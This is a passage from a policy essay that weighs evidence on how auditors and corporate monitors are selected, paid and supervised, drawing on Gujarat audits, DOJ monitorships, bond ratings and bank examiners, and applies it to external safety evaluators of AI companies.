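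Some evidence suggests that colleagues can counteract the bias. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King, 2002) found that managers in a laboratory game could bias auditors in their favour with friendly, non-binding talk. The bias disappeared when the auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to serve the group's goals. King took this as a challenge to the claim that auditors can't be independent. If this result holds outside the laboratory, an evaluator who works in a team and answers to a home organisation should be harder to win over than one who works alone among the company's staff.

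### Disclosing the conflict

A company that wants to keep choosing or paying its reviewers can at least disclose that it does. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, notes that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure somewhere. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, found that people who learn of an adviser's conflict generally don't discount the advice enough. Disclosure can also make the advice itself worse. Some advisers exaggerate more because they expect the audience to discount what they say, and some feel free to exaggerate more once they have given fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, reports further experiments on both motives.

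Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, or that feedback, penalties and social norms limit the damage. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the favourable results tend to come from experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers with a reputation to protect told clients what jars of coins were worth and had a reason to overstate the value of one jar. Deck and Tracy conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

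Gujarat's old system is a useful real-world comparison because the regulator knew that plants hired and paid their auditors. Auditors falsified their reports anyway, and the regulator responded by reading hardly any of them, which made honest audits as useless as false ones. AI companies should disclose who paid for a safety review, but readers still won't know how much to discount it, and reviewers may feel freer to favor the company once the payment is disclosed.

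### What back-checking requires

Back-checks in Gujarat were inexpensive and hard to dispute. The college's staff took the same kind of sample at the same outlet as the auditor, using the same technology and standard procedures, and compared the result with the legal limit. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proved little, but each auditor produced enough readings for the researchers to average out this variation and score the auditor fairly.

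Back-checks like these could catch a first reviewer's errors in some AI safety work. A second evaluator can rerun a test of hacking skill on the same version of a model if the company keeps that version and both evaluators have the same tools. A second reviewer can also easily check simple facts about a company, such as whether it logs everything its agents do or whether it ran a promised test before a launch.

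The most important judgements are harder to check. Suppose one reviewer concludes that a model is unlikely to deceive its users, and another, who has seen the same evidence, is less sure. Without an agreed way to measure this, an outsider can't tell whether the first was too lenient or the second too harsh. Gujarat's bonus could even do harm here, because it would reward reviewers for agreeing with the back-checker. The easiest way to agree is to guess what a typical colleague would say and leave out anything unusual, so a reviewer who noticed a danger that nobody else had thought of would lose money by reporting it.

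Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative that might suit AI better, in which whoever employs the reviewer secretly changes something and sees whether the reviewer reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute because pollution already varies by itself. Planting a known fault makes it possible to test reviewers where nobody can check their findings by measuring again. For instance, a trusted third party could insert records of a serious but fictitious incident into a company's logs without telling the evaluators or the managers they deal with. If the incident never appears in the report, either the evaluators missed it or somebody persuaded them to drop it. The method needs the cooperation of a few people inside the company, and it measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

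Random assignment has a different problem, which is that there are few AI evaluators to assign. The Gujarat trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and had more volunteers than it could use, whereas OpenAI's programme began with four evaluators. A lottery among four would stop a company from picking its favourite, but each evaluator would still expect to meet the same few companies repeatedly, so it would have reason to stay on good terms with all of them. Evaluators also have different expertise, so a lottery could send experts on biological weapons to a company whose most pressing weakness is its computer security.

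Learning how an AI company works takes far longer than sampling a chimney's emissions. Where a reviewer has to learn a client's business first, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. Fewer reviewers would then have to start from scratch, but each would have more time to grow close to the company's staff.

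## Statistical studies of monitorships and other third-party reviews

Prosecutors decide which companies need a corporate monitor, rather than assigning monitors at random as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors. Researchers therefore have to infer from court files and penalty records whether monitored companies behaved better than they otherwise would have. The main study of this kind covers only 59 monitorships. Factory auditors, credit-rating agencies and bank examiners have much larger records, which allow fairer comparisons, although these reviewers do different jobs from corporate monitors.

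### Which companies get a monitor

Research on American corporate settlements relies heavily on the Corporate Prosecution Registry, a public database run by the law professor Brandon Garrett. According to AALS's *UVA Law Professor Launches Corporate Crime Database*, it opened with 3,028 settlements from the previous 25 years, of which only 350 involved large public companies. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, calculate from the registry that more than half of the cases against listed companies end in a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, compared with about 13% of all corporate cases.

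*The evolution of corporate criminal settlements* (Alexander 2015) reports that prosecutors settled only eleven criminal cases with public companies in 1997 and about four times as many in 2011. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (2020) found that penalties fell sharply between the last twenty months of the Obama administration and a similar period under Trump. Administrations have also disagreed about how often to use monitors. This is useful to researchers because it means that whether a company got a monitor depended partly on who was in office, and not only on how badly the company had behaved.

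Gallo and colleagues collected 193 agreements that the US Department of Justice made with listed companies between 2001 and 2019. Fifty-nine of these (31%) required a monitor, for an average of 31 months. Nearly half of the monitors were assigned to companies accused of breaking the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials.

Companies that reported their own wrongdoing were about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor, so on this point prosecutors roughly followed the rule that Arlen and Kahan proposed. Companies that paid the largest penalties were 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to get one than those that paid the smallest. Companies with few independent directors were also more likely to get one, while a company's size and profitability made no clear difference.

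When prosecutors require a company to have a monitor, they usually require other changes too. Kaal and Lacine, in *The Effect of Deferred and Non-Prosecution Agreements on Corporate Governance*, catalogued the changes that prosecutors write into such agreements, from new directors to new compliance departments. In the sample that Gallo and colleagues studied, 78% of the agreements with a monitor also required changes to the board, compared with 40% of the others. Any improvement at a monitored company may therefore be partly due to its new directors.

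### Why a raw comparison misleads

Suppose that two groups of companies settle with prosecutors in the same year. The first group contains worse offenders and has been committing 100 violations a year in total, while the second has been committing 50. Only the first group gets monitors. The shock of being caught cuts violations by 10% in both groups, and the monitors cut the first group's remaining violations by 20%.

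| | Violations a year before | Violations a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a monitor | 100 | 72 | −28% |
| Companies without a monitor | 50 | 45 | −10% |

Economists estimate the monitors' effect by comparing the change in violations at the monitored companies with the change at the others, a method called difference-in-differences. Without monitors, violations at the first group would have fallen by 10%, as they did at the others, from 100 to 90. They fell to 72, which is 20% below the 90 expected without monitors. Comparing the two groups only after the settlement could suggest that monitors make things worse, because the monitored companies committed 60% more violations than the others. Looking only at the monitored companies would credit the monitors with the whole 28% fall, some of which would have happened anyway.

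The method works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the monitors, and they might not have. For instance, prosecutors may step in after a few unusually bad years, which tend to be followed by more ordinary ones anyway. That would make the monitors look more effective than they are.

Arguments about corporate crime often rest on comparisons that don't adjust for differences between companies. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* points to large companies that repeatedly signed agreements to avoid prosecution, and concludes that the agreements "do not prevent corporate recidivism". Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, compared listed companies that signed such agreements between 2003 and 2018 with others that pleaded guilty in the same period. Most repeat offenders had signed agreements. But after adjusting for other differences, Shirley found that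 companies with agreements were less likely to face another criminal prosecution and less likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission over their accounts.

Shirley also found that these companies went on to break more federal, state and local regulations, which gives some support to Public Citizen's view. The fall in prosecutions may partly reflect prosecutors' choices, since the department that signed the agreement also decides whether to prosecute the company again. Regulatory penalties come from many agencies with no such stake in the agreement. Most of these agreements did not include a monitor, so the study provides little evidence about monitors.

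### Violations during and after a monitorship

To find out what monitors add, Gallo and colleagues compared companies that had an agreement and a monitor with companies that had only an agreement. They counted violations using Violation Tracker, the non-profit Good Jobs First's database of penalties from 47 federal agencies. The sampled companies had 8,820 violations between 2000 and 2019, over 60% of them breaches of employment or environmental law.

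While monitors were on site, monitored companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than expected from the comparison group. After the monitors left, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Gallo and colleagues translate the reduction into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, which seems far too high. They apply the percentages to the average company's 46 violations, but those took 20 years to accumulate. At that rate, a company would commit about six violations during a 31-month monitorship, so the monitor would prevent one or two. Monitors cost roughly 2% of the company's net income, and monitored companies produced fewer patents, even after the monitor left. Whether a monitor is worth the money depends on how serious the prevented violations are, which a count doesn't measure.

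The percentage is fairly robust. The two groups had followed similar trends before the agreements, although prosecutors had judged the monitored group to be in greater need of a monitor. When Gallo and colleagues compared only companies of similar size, with similar penalties, boards and records of self-reporting, the reduction was 23% to 25%. Matching companies by the wording of their agreements gave a reduction of 18% or 19%, with weaker statistical support. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected monitored companies as often as before, relative to the others, so regulators do not seem to have simply reduced their scrutiny while a monitor was there.

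A larger worry is that the database contains only violations that an agency discovered and penalised. A good monitor may uncover old violations that the company then has to report, which would raise the count even as conduct improved. A monitored company might also just get better at avoiding penalties, which would lower the count. The true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

The study's best-known finding, that the improvement disappears when the monitor leaves, is less well supported than the improvement itself. The basic estimate for the years after the monitor leaves is 9% fewer violations, with a margin of error from about 26% fewer to 12% more. Fifty-nine monitorships are too few to tell whether the improvement disappears or mostly lasts.

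Gallo and colleagues also measured how often executives used words related to ethics and compliance when answering questions from investors. The measure rose by about a quarter at monitored companies during the monitorship. They conclude that this change did not last either, but their estimates for the later years are slightly higher, though less precise, than those for the monitorship. The measure is also rough, because executives can talk about compliance without doing much about it.

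The changes in executives' language lasted longer where the monitor had done the job before or stayed for longer. Only a quarter of the monitors had previous experience, while 72% were former prosecutors. For AI companies, this modestly supports using evaluators who know the work and stay for years, though a long stay risks capture.

The study cannot show which features of a monitorship matter, because the monitored companies varied little in who paid the monitor and whom the monitor reported to. An AI company that invites an evaluator in without giving anyone power comparable to the prosecutors' should not assume it will get the same 18% to 25% effect.

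Some evidence also suggests that monitors reassure outsiders. Shirley cites 2022 research by Files and colleagues, which found that audit fees fell and financial reports gained credibility when a company had a monitor. If the improvement in behaviour does fade, outsiders may keep some of that trust after it is no longer justified.

### Police departments with and without a monitor

The Justice Department also investigates police forces, which provides a separate test of whether reform agreements work better when someone checks compliance. Some investigations end in a consent decree, a reform agreement that a court enforces. The court often appoints a team to monitor progress. In *Consent decrees can reduce the number of police-related killings*, Goh used national data on more than 900 departments to compare the number of people killed by police with and without such agreements.

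LSE's summary (2020) reports 29% fewer deaths where a court had appointed monitors, and no significant change where a decree had no monitor. Taken at face value, this means a promise to reform achieves little unless an outsider reports on it to a judge. This finding is relevant to the reporting line because the judge can enforce the decree against a department that stalls.

However, the federal programme had produced only 20 consent decrees by 2017, so the result depends on few departments. A significant fall in one group and no significant fall in another also doesn't establish that the groups differ, particularly when both are small.

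Goh also found that deaths rose by 85% in departments that received a technical assistance letter, in which the government recommends changes without a binding agreement. A letter of advice is unlikely to make officers kill more people. More probably, those departments were already getting worse, or a few deaths had a large effect on a small sample. Either problem could also have distorted the 29% figure.

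A study's conclusions also depend on which outcome it measures. In *Policing the Police*, the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer (2020) looked at crime instead of police killings. They found that federal investigations usually reduced crime, but that in five cities where the investigation followed a widely publicised death, there were almost 900 additional homicides over two years. They think the most likely reason is that officers abruptly did less policing. They studied investigations, not monitors, but a court-appointed monitor who counts only misconduct would miss this kind of harm.

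Chicago's police department has been under a consent decree with an independent monitor since 2019. The Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* found no appreciable effect on police conduct or on public opinion of the department. But the reforms were still under way, and one city's record can't show what would have happened there without a monitor, so the police evidence is suggestive at best.

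### Factory audits and who paid for them

There is much more evidence on auditors than on monitors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Large brands commission such audits to check that their suppliers obey codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The audits sometimes fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

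One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009. Each factory had at least two, so Short and colleagues could compare audits of the same factory, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as industry or location. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid (an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5).

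With so many audits, this is unlikely to be due to chance. But nobody randomised who paid, and the researchers included payment only as a control while studying other questions. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and people in the industry told the researchers that the decision did not depend on a factory's violations or its managers' attitude. If that is right, the 8% mostly reflects what auditors were willing to find or report.

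The effect is much smaller than in Gujarat, where the reform more than doubled the share of violations that auditors reported. This may be because Gujarat's factories had both chosen and paid their auditors before the reform, whereas here the brand usually controlled the audit even when the factory paid. A lenient auditor could please the factory but might lose the brand's business. The two settings differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that a company gains more influence over a reviewer by choosing it than by paying it.

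The team's makeup mattered about as much as who paid. Teams with at least one woman reported roughly 6% more violations than all-male teams. Teams also reported about one more violation for every seven additional training courses their best-trained member had taken. They found slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before, even after Short and colleagues allowed for factories' tendency to do better with each successive audit. Returning auditors may have grown friendly with the managers, or they may have rechecked the same things and missed new problems. Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors. The effect could be larger for an evaluator embedded in an AI company, although an embedded evaluator also learns things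 that a visitor wouldn't.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two main agencies, used to charge the investors who read the ratings. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P followed in 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) tests whether charging issuers affects ratings, using the four years when Moody's charged issuers and S&P did not. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so anything that made bonds in general safer or riskier should have affected both. During those four years, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

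S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greater. This fits the earlier model, in which a more valuable client is a greater temptation. An unrelated change at S&P in 1974 would be unlikely to have affected only those bonds.

But higher ratings may be just as honest. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, a 2014 study of the same switch, found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner, relative to agencies paid by investors. It interprets the higher ratings as better informed. This is an important objection because defaults show which ratings were right, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared one agency's ratings with another's.

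Both could be true if payment affects access as well as independence. A company that pays for a rating may also be more willing to share its internal records, so the agency learns more even as it becomes more reluctant to offend. In the earlier formula, r can still rise if the gain in access outweighs the loss of independence. Payment from an AI company could affect an evaluator in the same two ways. The bond evidence shows fairly convincingly that the payer can influence the rating, but it does not show that ratings became less accurate overall.

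### Banks with two examiners

In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two grade the same bank under the same rules. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, which were examined every 12 or 18 months.

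Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervision. This study has the strongest design of these studies because a fixed schedule determined which supervisor came next, so neither the bank nor the supervisor could arrange for a lenient examination in a bad year.

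Agarwal and colleagues found that banks whose state supervisors had been more lenient, relative to federal ones, were more likely to get into severe trouble later. An earlier version of the paper, from 2012, also reported more bank failures in the more lenient states. These findings count against the possibility that state supervisors were right to be gentler, for example because they knew the local banks better.

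It is less clear why the states were more lenient. The 2012 version attributed part of the difference to regulatory capture by the industry. The 2013 version instead emphasised the states' greater concern for the local economy and differences in staff and funding, and found no evidence that examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by the banks. Examiners can evidently be too lenient without personal reward if the authority that receives their findings does not want bad news.

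This is the clearest evidence on the reporting line, and it complicates the banking precedent that Amodei cited for embedded evaluators. Both sets of examiners were public officials with legal powers, yet one was much tougher than the other. A government that appoints AI evaluators but also wants the jobs and tax revenue that AI companies bring might end up with lenient ones. It would also need to give them enough staff and money.

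The rotation is worth copying. Researchers could measure how lenient state examiners were only because federal examiners took turns with them at the same banks. Two AI evaluators could likewise alternate at the same company and apply the same tests. A persistent gap between their findings would show that at least one of them was wrong. Rotation requires only two competent organisations, whereas a lottery needs many more to work well.

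### The missing evidence on access and publication

How reviewers are paid and whom they report to have each been tested reasonably well at least once. How they are selected has been tested less well, because outside Gujarat selection mostly changes together with something else. None of these studies varied what reviewers could see or publish, which is what AI evaluators and the companies have argued about most. Researchers could learn something by comparing companies whose monitors published their reports with companies whose monitors did not, but Gallo and colleagues note that most monitors' reports never become public and those that do are heavily redacted.

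## How monitors are selected, paid and supervised: rules, official audits and interviews

Federal prosecutors in the United States began using corporate monitors in the mid-1990s. Until March 2008, according to an article on Mondaq (2008), individual prosecutors in field offices ran the selection process without formal guidance. The Justice Department has since issued a series of memoranda on monitors, and most of their rules respond to a specific complaint, usually about favouritism or cost.

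### The Zimmer appointment

In 2007, five makers of artificial hips and knees settled allegations that they had paid surgeons to use their products. Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, required all five to accept monitors. For Zimmer, he chose the consulting firm of John Ashcroft, who as attorney general had been Christie's boss until 2005. Zimmer disclosed that it expected to pay the firm between $28 million and $52 million over 18 months.

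A prosecutor had given Ashcroft, a former boss, a very large contract without any competition and at someone else's expense. Ashcroft's firm may have been well suited to the job, but outsiders had no way to tell whether it was chosen for merit or friendship.

The following March, as Congress was looking into the matter, the acting deputy attorney general, Craig Morford, issued the first department-wide guidance on corporate monitors. The guidance contained nine principles, according to *DOJ Issues Guidelines on Corporate Monitors*, a summary by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Prosecutors had to choose on merit from at least three candidates, avoid conflicts of interest and consult senior officials first. Morford also required a committee that included an ethics adviser, and barred the company from hiring its monitor for at least a year after the job ended.

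### From shortlist to appointment

*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets the current procedure for the U.S. Department of Justice's Criminal Division, which handles many of the largest corporate cases. Matthew Galeotti led the division at the time. The memorandum does not bind local US attorneys' offices, but every part of the department that settles with companies has had to adopt or publish a selection process since 2022, according to the department's *Monitor Selection Policy*.

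| Step | Who acts | Problem the step addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the case needs a monitor | Section chief and head of the Criminal Division | Monitors imposed out of habit or as a punishment |
| Propose three to five candidates | The company's lawyers | Prosecutors giving work to friends |
| Interview the candidates and recommend one | Prosecutors on the case and their supervisors | Unqualified or conflicted candidates |
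| Vote on the recommendation | Committee of four, including an ethics official | One official controlling the choice |
| Review the committee's choice | Head of the Criminal Division, who cannot choose or veto alone | One official controlling the choice |
| Give final approval | Deputy attorney general's office | Favouritism within the division |

The settlement must describe the monitor's qualifications, tasks and term. Unlike the settlements that Khanna and Dickinson examined, it must also explain how to replace the monitor. The company has about a month to submit its list of candidates and say which one it prefers. Each candidate certifies that they have not worked for the company in the past two years and have no financial interest in it. Prosecutors can reject the whole list and ask for more names. If the company stalls, they can propose their own candidates. The parties aim to finish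 the selection within 60 business days of signing the settlement.

These rules address the problem that Zimmer exposed, but they do so by letting the company choose the candidates first. Prosecutors can exclude a candidate who is unqualified or has ties to the company. They will find it much harder to exclude one who is experienced, respected and known for being lenient with companies, and a company has good reason to propose such people. The safeguards also don't cover the monitor's ties to the law firm that draws up the list. A monitor who wants more work needs defence lawyers to nominate them for other clients, and nothing in the memorandum stops the monitor from trying to please those lawyers.

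The department has changed how long a company must wait before hiring its former monitor. Morford's minimum was one year, the 2023 rules required three, and Galeotti's memorandum requires two. The wait matters because a well-paid job afterwards could reward a lenient monitor as effectively as a higher fee. A longer wait makes the reward less certain, though it also deters some good candidates.

### Fees, work plans and reports

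Once the department has approved a monitor, the company signs a contract with the monitor and pays the bills, which can be very large. Glencore, a mining and trading group that pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation, paid its two monitors a combined $142 million in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (2025).

Galeotti's memorandum sets rules meant to prevent the padding that Khanna and Dickinson feared. Every new settlement that requires a monitor must cap hourly rates. The monitor must submit a budget for the whole job with the first work plan, then an updated estimate before each phase, and can't begin the phase until the Criminal Division approves the estimate. The monitor needs written permission to exceed it. The company, the monitor and the prosecutors must also meet at least twice a year, partly to catch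 overreach early.

This is a sensible way to limit open-ended bills, but a monitor can't know in advance what an investigation will find. If the monitor finds signs of a deeper problem late in a phase, someone has to justify the extra spending to officials whose own guidance stresses saving money. The memorandum also ties the monitor's costs to the severity of the original crime and to the company's profits, size and risks. That makes sense for a bribery case, but a company with small profits could still cause enormous harm.

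The work plan sets out what the monitor will examine and when. *Building Trust From Day One* (2026), a guide for monitors by the law firm Winston Taylor, recommends that the plan list site visits, data requests and dates for feedback, so that the company doesn't fear a "runaway monitor". According to the guide, companies readily explain how they are organised but often resist questions about the original wrongdoing or current whistle-blower complaints. It advises the monitor to find out why before assuming bad faith, since the company may fear that the monitor wants to reopen a settled case. This advice is reasonable, but the topics a company would rather avoid are also where the monitor is most likely to find a serious fault.

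*Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies, describes the terms of recent monitorships at Glencore, the defence contractor Raytheon and TD Bank. The monitors had wide access to facilities, systems, records and staff, and typically ran their own tests. They sent each report to the company and the Justice Department at the same time, and could decide whether to show the company a draft first. The company had to carry out every recommendation by a deadline unless it persuaded the department otherwise.

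These last two rules probably do more to make a monitor effective than anything in the selection process. The company can't hold back a report that prosecutors already have, and if it ignores a recommendation, it has to defend that choice to people who can reopen the case. At the end, the monitor certifies whether the compliance programme is good enough to prevent a repeat, and the company's leaders make a similar statement under penalty of law. An agreement published by the U.S. Department of Justice lets prosecutors extend the term by up to a year if the company breaks its promises, or end it early if they decide the company no longer needs the monitor.

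In 2025, prosecutors in some settlements, including Boeing's, accepted an independent compliance consultant, a weaker substitute for a monitor. According to Gibson Dunn's comparison of the two roles, Boeing's consultant writes the work plan jointly with the company, observes the company's own tests and takes its input on reports. The company can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason, and the agreement does not specify what the consultant may see. An evaluator that an AI company invites in has no prosecutor to insist on a monitor's terms, so the consultant's terms are the more natural starting point.

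### What official auditors found in 2009

A year after the Morford memorandum, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Justice Department's use of monitors. In June 2009, the GAO recommended that prosecutors record how and why they chose each monitor, because without a record nobody could check that they had chosen on merit. The department agreed, and its current rules require prosecutors to keep a written recommendation on file.

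GAO's November 2009 testimony, *Corporate Crime*, found that prosecutors had followed the 2008 guidance when selecting monitors after it was issued. The auditors examined all 152 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements signed since 1993 and interviewed representatives of 13 companies that had monitors. More than half of the monitors had previously worked for the Justice Department, which some companies considered an advantage.

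Representatives of more than half of the 13 companies complained about the cost of their monitor, the scope of the job or the amount of work done. Some did not know that they could take a complaint to the department, and others were reluctant to. Prosecutors said they were willing to step in but expected companies to manage the contract themselves. In 2010 the department told prosecutors to explain in each agreement the department's role in disputes.

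The GAO acknowledged that thirteen companies are too few to show how common these problems were. The interviews were also unlikely to reveal whether monitors were too lenient, because a company that pays for a monitor will notice if the monitor does too much but has little reason to complain about leniency.

The GAO's most important finding, in a second report in December, was that the department had no measure of whether its agreements, with or without monitors, reduced corporate crime. The GAO urged the department to evaluate the agreements. Prosecutors were following careful rules for choosing monitors without knowing whether the monitors did any good. Another 14 years passed before Gallo and colleagues estimated monitors' effect on violations.

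### What monitors do, and for whom

For *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (2009), Cristie Ford and David Hess interviewed people with direct experience of monitorships. They found that monitors tended to concentrate on written policies, training and controls, which are easier to inspect and report on than a company's culture. Monitors can in principle help a company find out why its employees broke the law and change the habits and pressures that led them to do it, but they often fell short of this in practice.

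Interviews can't establish how often this happens or whether the narrower work fails, but the explanation is plausible and fits the other evidence. A lawyer with a fixed term and a defined task can show a prosecutor that a company has a new policy far more easily than that managers have stopped rewarding people who ignore it. A reviewer at an AI company would face the same temptation, because checking that the company has a written procedure for pausing a dangerous training run takes an afternoon, while finding out whether anyone would dare to use it might take months.

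Part of the difficulty is that the monitor has an unusual relationship with the company. In *The Monitor-"Client" Relationship* (2014), the law professor Veronica Root Martinez, writing as Veronica Root, traced how the job had moved from checking that a company obeyed a court order towards advising it on its reforms. The company pays for this advice and is supposed to benefit from it, much as a client would, but it can't direct the monitor. The Morford memorandum described the monitor as an independent third party who works for neither the company nor the government.

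The law normally keeps a company's conversations with its own lawyer confidential, but Winston Taylor points out that this protection doesn't cover what the company tells a monitor. Employees who answer a monitor's questions may therefore be giving evidence against their employer. Companies worry about this even when they have nothing new to hide, because anyone suing over the original misconduct would want to see the answers.

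The advisory role also makes it harder to judge the result, because monitors are partly assessing their own work. A monitor who has spent two years recommending changes must eventually certify that the resulting programme works. Having somebody else do the final certification would deal with this bias. Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that a flat fee would not remove it, and no selection rule deals with it.

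### How policy swings with the administration

The procedure for choosing monitors has changed slowly since 2008. Official enthusiasm for having them at all has changed with each administration.

In 2018, during President Trump's first term, the head of the Criminal Division, Brian Benczkowski, told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's costs against its benefits. A summary on JD Supra read the memorandum as telling prosecutors to require monitors only where clearly warranted, and the lawyers Sandick and Kurtz thought it raised the internal hurdles to requiring one. In October 2021, under President Biden, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco restated that monitors could be useful in every kind of settlement. *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Polite, 2023) put the new approach into the division's rules. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors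 and Monitor Selection Considerations* explains that prosecutors were to start with no presumption for or against a monitor and consider ten factors. The rules on independence now also covered the monitor's team, because a colleague with a conflict of interest could otherwise have done much of the work.

The number of monitorships imposed did not always match the policy in the memoranda. According to Winston Taylor, the division's Fraud Section imposed five in 2022 but none in 2023, the year of Polite's memorandum.

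Galeotti's memorandum of May 2025 allows a monitor only where one is necessary. Prosecutors must consider how likely the company is to repeat a crime that significantly affects US interests, and whether a regulator already supervises it well enough. They must also consider the state of its compliance programme and whether it can test that programme itself. New leadership or a changed culture counts against a monitor, much as Arlen and Kahan recommended. The regulatory factor favours a monitor if the industry has no strong regulator, or if the company broke the law while a regulator was supervising it.

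In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a policy for all its criminal cases under which prosecutors will not require monitors for companies that report their own misconduct and fully cooperate (Debevoise, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). That month, the Criminal Division's web page, *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement*, listed both this policy and Galeotti's memorandum.

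The US Justice Department has almost stopped requiring new monitors. Gibson Dunn found none in the 2025 settlements of the Criminal Division or the US attorneys' offices, while Winston Taylor counted one. Of the 39 companies the Fraud Section was overseeing, 33 reported on their own compliance and six had independent monitors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*.

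### Monitorships that ended early

The department also reconsidered monitorships that companies had already accepted. In spring 2025 it told monitors to stop work during the review. Bloomberg Law reported that companies and monitors met senior officials separately to argue for or against continuing. Both had money at stake because the companies paid the monitors.

By autumn 2025, US prosecutors had ended or agreed to end monitorships at three companies, involving four monitors in all. Gibson Dunn lists Glencore, whose two monitors left in March, and a unit of the British bank NatWest, whose monitor left in September. CryptoRank's *Binance close to DOJ deal to scrap $4.3B oversight monitor* adds the shipbuilder Austal USA and reports that NatWest and Austal accepted stricter self-reporting in exchange. Lynch and Prentice (2025), in *US to keep monitors in place for TD Bank, Balfour Beatty*,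 reported that after its review the Justice Department would keep monitors at TD Bank and at Balfour Beatty, a military housing company.

The main case in 2026 was Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, which had agreed to monitors for both the Justice Department and the Treasury after admitting to money-laundering and sanctions violations. CryptoRank described the Treasury's monitor as the only one still active in September 2025. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Binance employees had found $1.7 billion in transfers to Iranian entities. In April, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked the Justice Department whether its monitor had reported any misconduct, whether Binance had obstructed the monitor's work and whether officials had discussed ending the monitorship early. Binance maintained that its compliance programme was rigorous, according to Fortune (2026). In May, the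 company said it was cooperating with "the independent monitor", according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026).

Ending a monitorship early can make sense if the company has fixed its problems, because keeping the monitor for another year would waste money. Glencore said it had made significant progress, but the department's only explanation for its decision was that it had "assessed the facts and circumstances". Without the monitors' reports, outsiders can't tell whether Glencore had fixed its problems or officials had lost interest. These cases show that a monitor can lose authority halfway through a term when officials' priorities change.

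### Skilled persons in Britain

In Britain, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets financial regulators require a report on a bank, insurer or other financial firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, consulting or law firm. The regulator defines the questions. It can tell the firm to hire a reviewer whom the regulator has nominated or approved, or it can appoint the reviewer directly, usually from a panel of firms it has already vetted. The firm under review pays in both cases.

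A US monitor is normally appointed after prosecutors have built a criminal case, which is too late to prevent the first disaster. A British regulator can order a review earlier, when something looks wrong. The review may diagnose a suspected weakness, check on a known risk or oversee fixes, and it is usually narrower than a monitorship. This approach requires a regulator with legal powers over the whole industry and enough expertise to ask the right questions.

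Comparing findings under the two methods of appointment could also help separate the effect of selection from that of payment, a question the Gujarat trial left open. The firm pays under both methods but has a say in the choice under only one. A simple comparison wouldn't be enough, because regulators may appoint directly when they already distrust the firm. But in routine cases they could decide at random who makes the appointment, at almost no extra cost.

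British reviews are no more public than American ones. UK law restricts what regulators can disclose about a firm without its consent. When the consultancy Promontory examined how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, the regulator at first published only a summary. Parliament's Treasury Committee published the full report in February 2018, well over a year after Promontory finished it.

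### Whether to publish monitors' reports

Settlements and court orders often require that monitors' reports stay confidential, and in 2017 a federal appeals court kept the report on the bank HSBC sealed. There are good reasons for secrecy. Employees may speak more freely if their words won't be published. A report may describe trade secrets, private customer data or a weakness that criminals could exploit before the company fixes it. Companies also fear that a frank account of their faults will help people sue them, so they have a reason to tell the monitor as little as the agreement allows.

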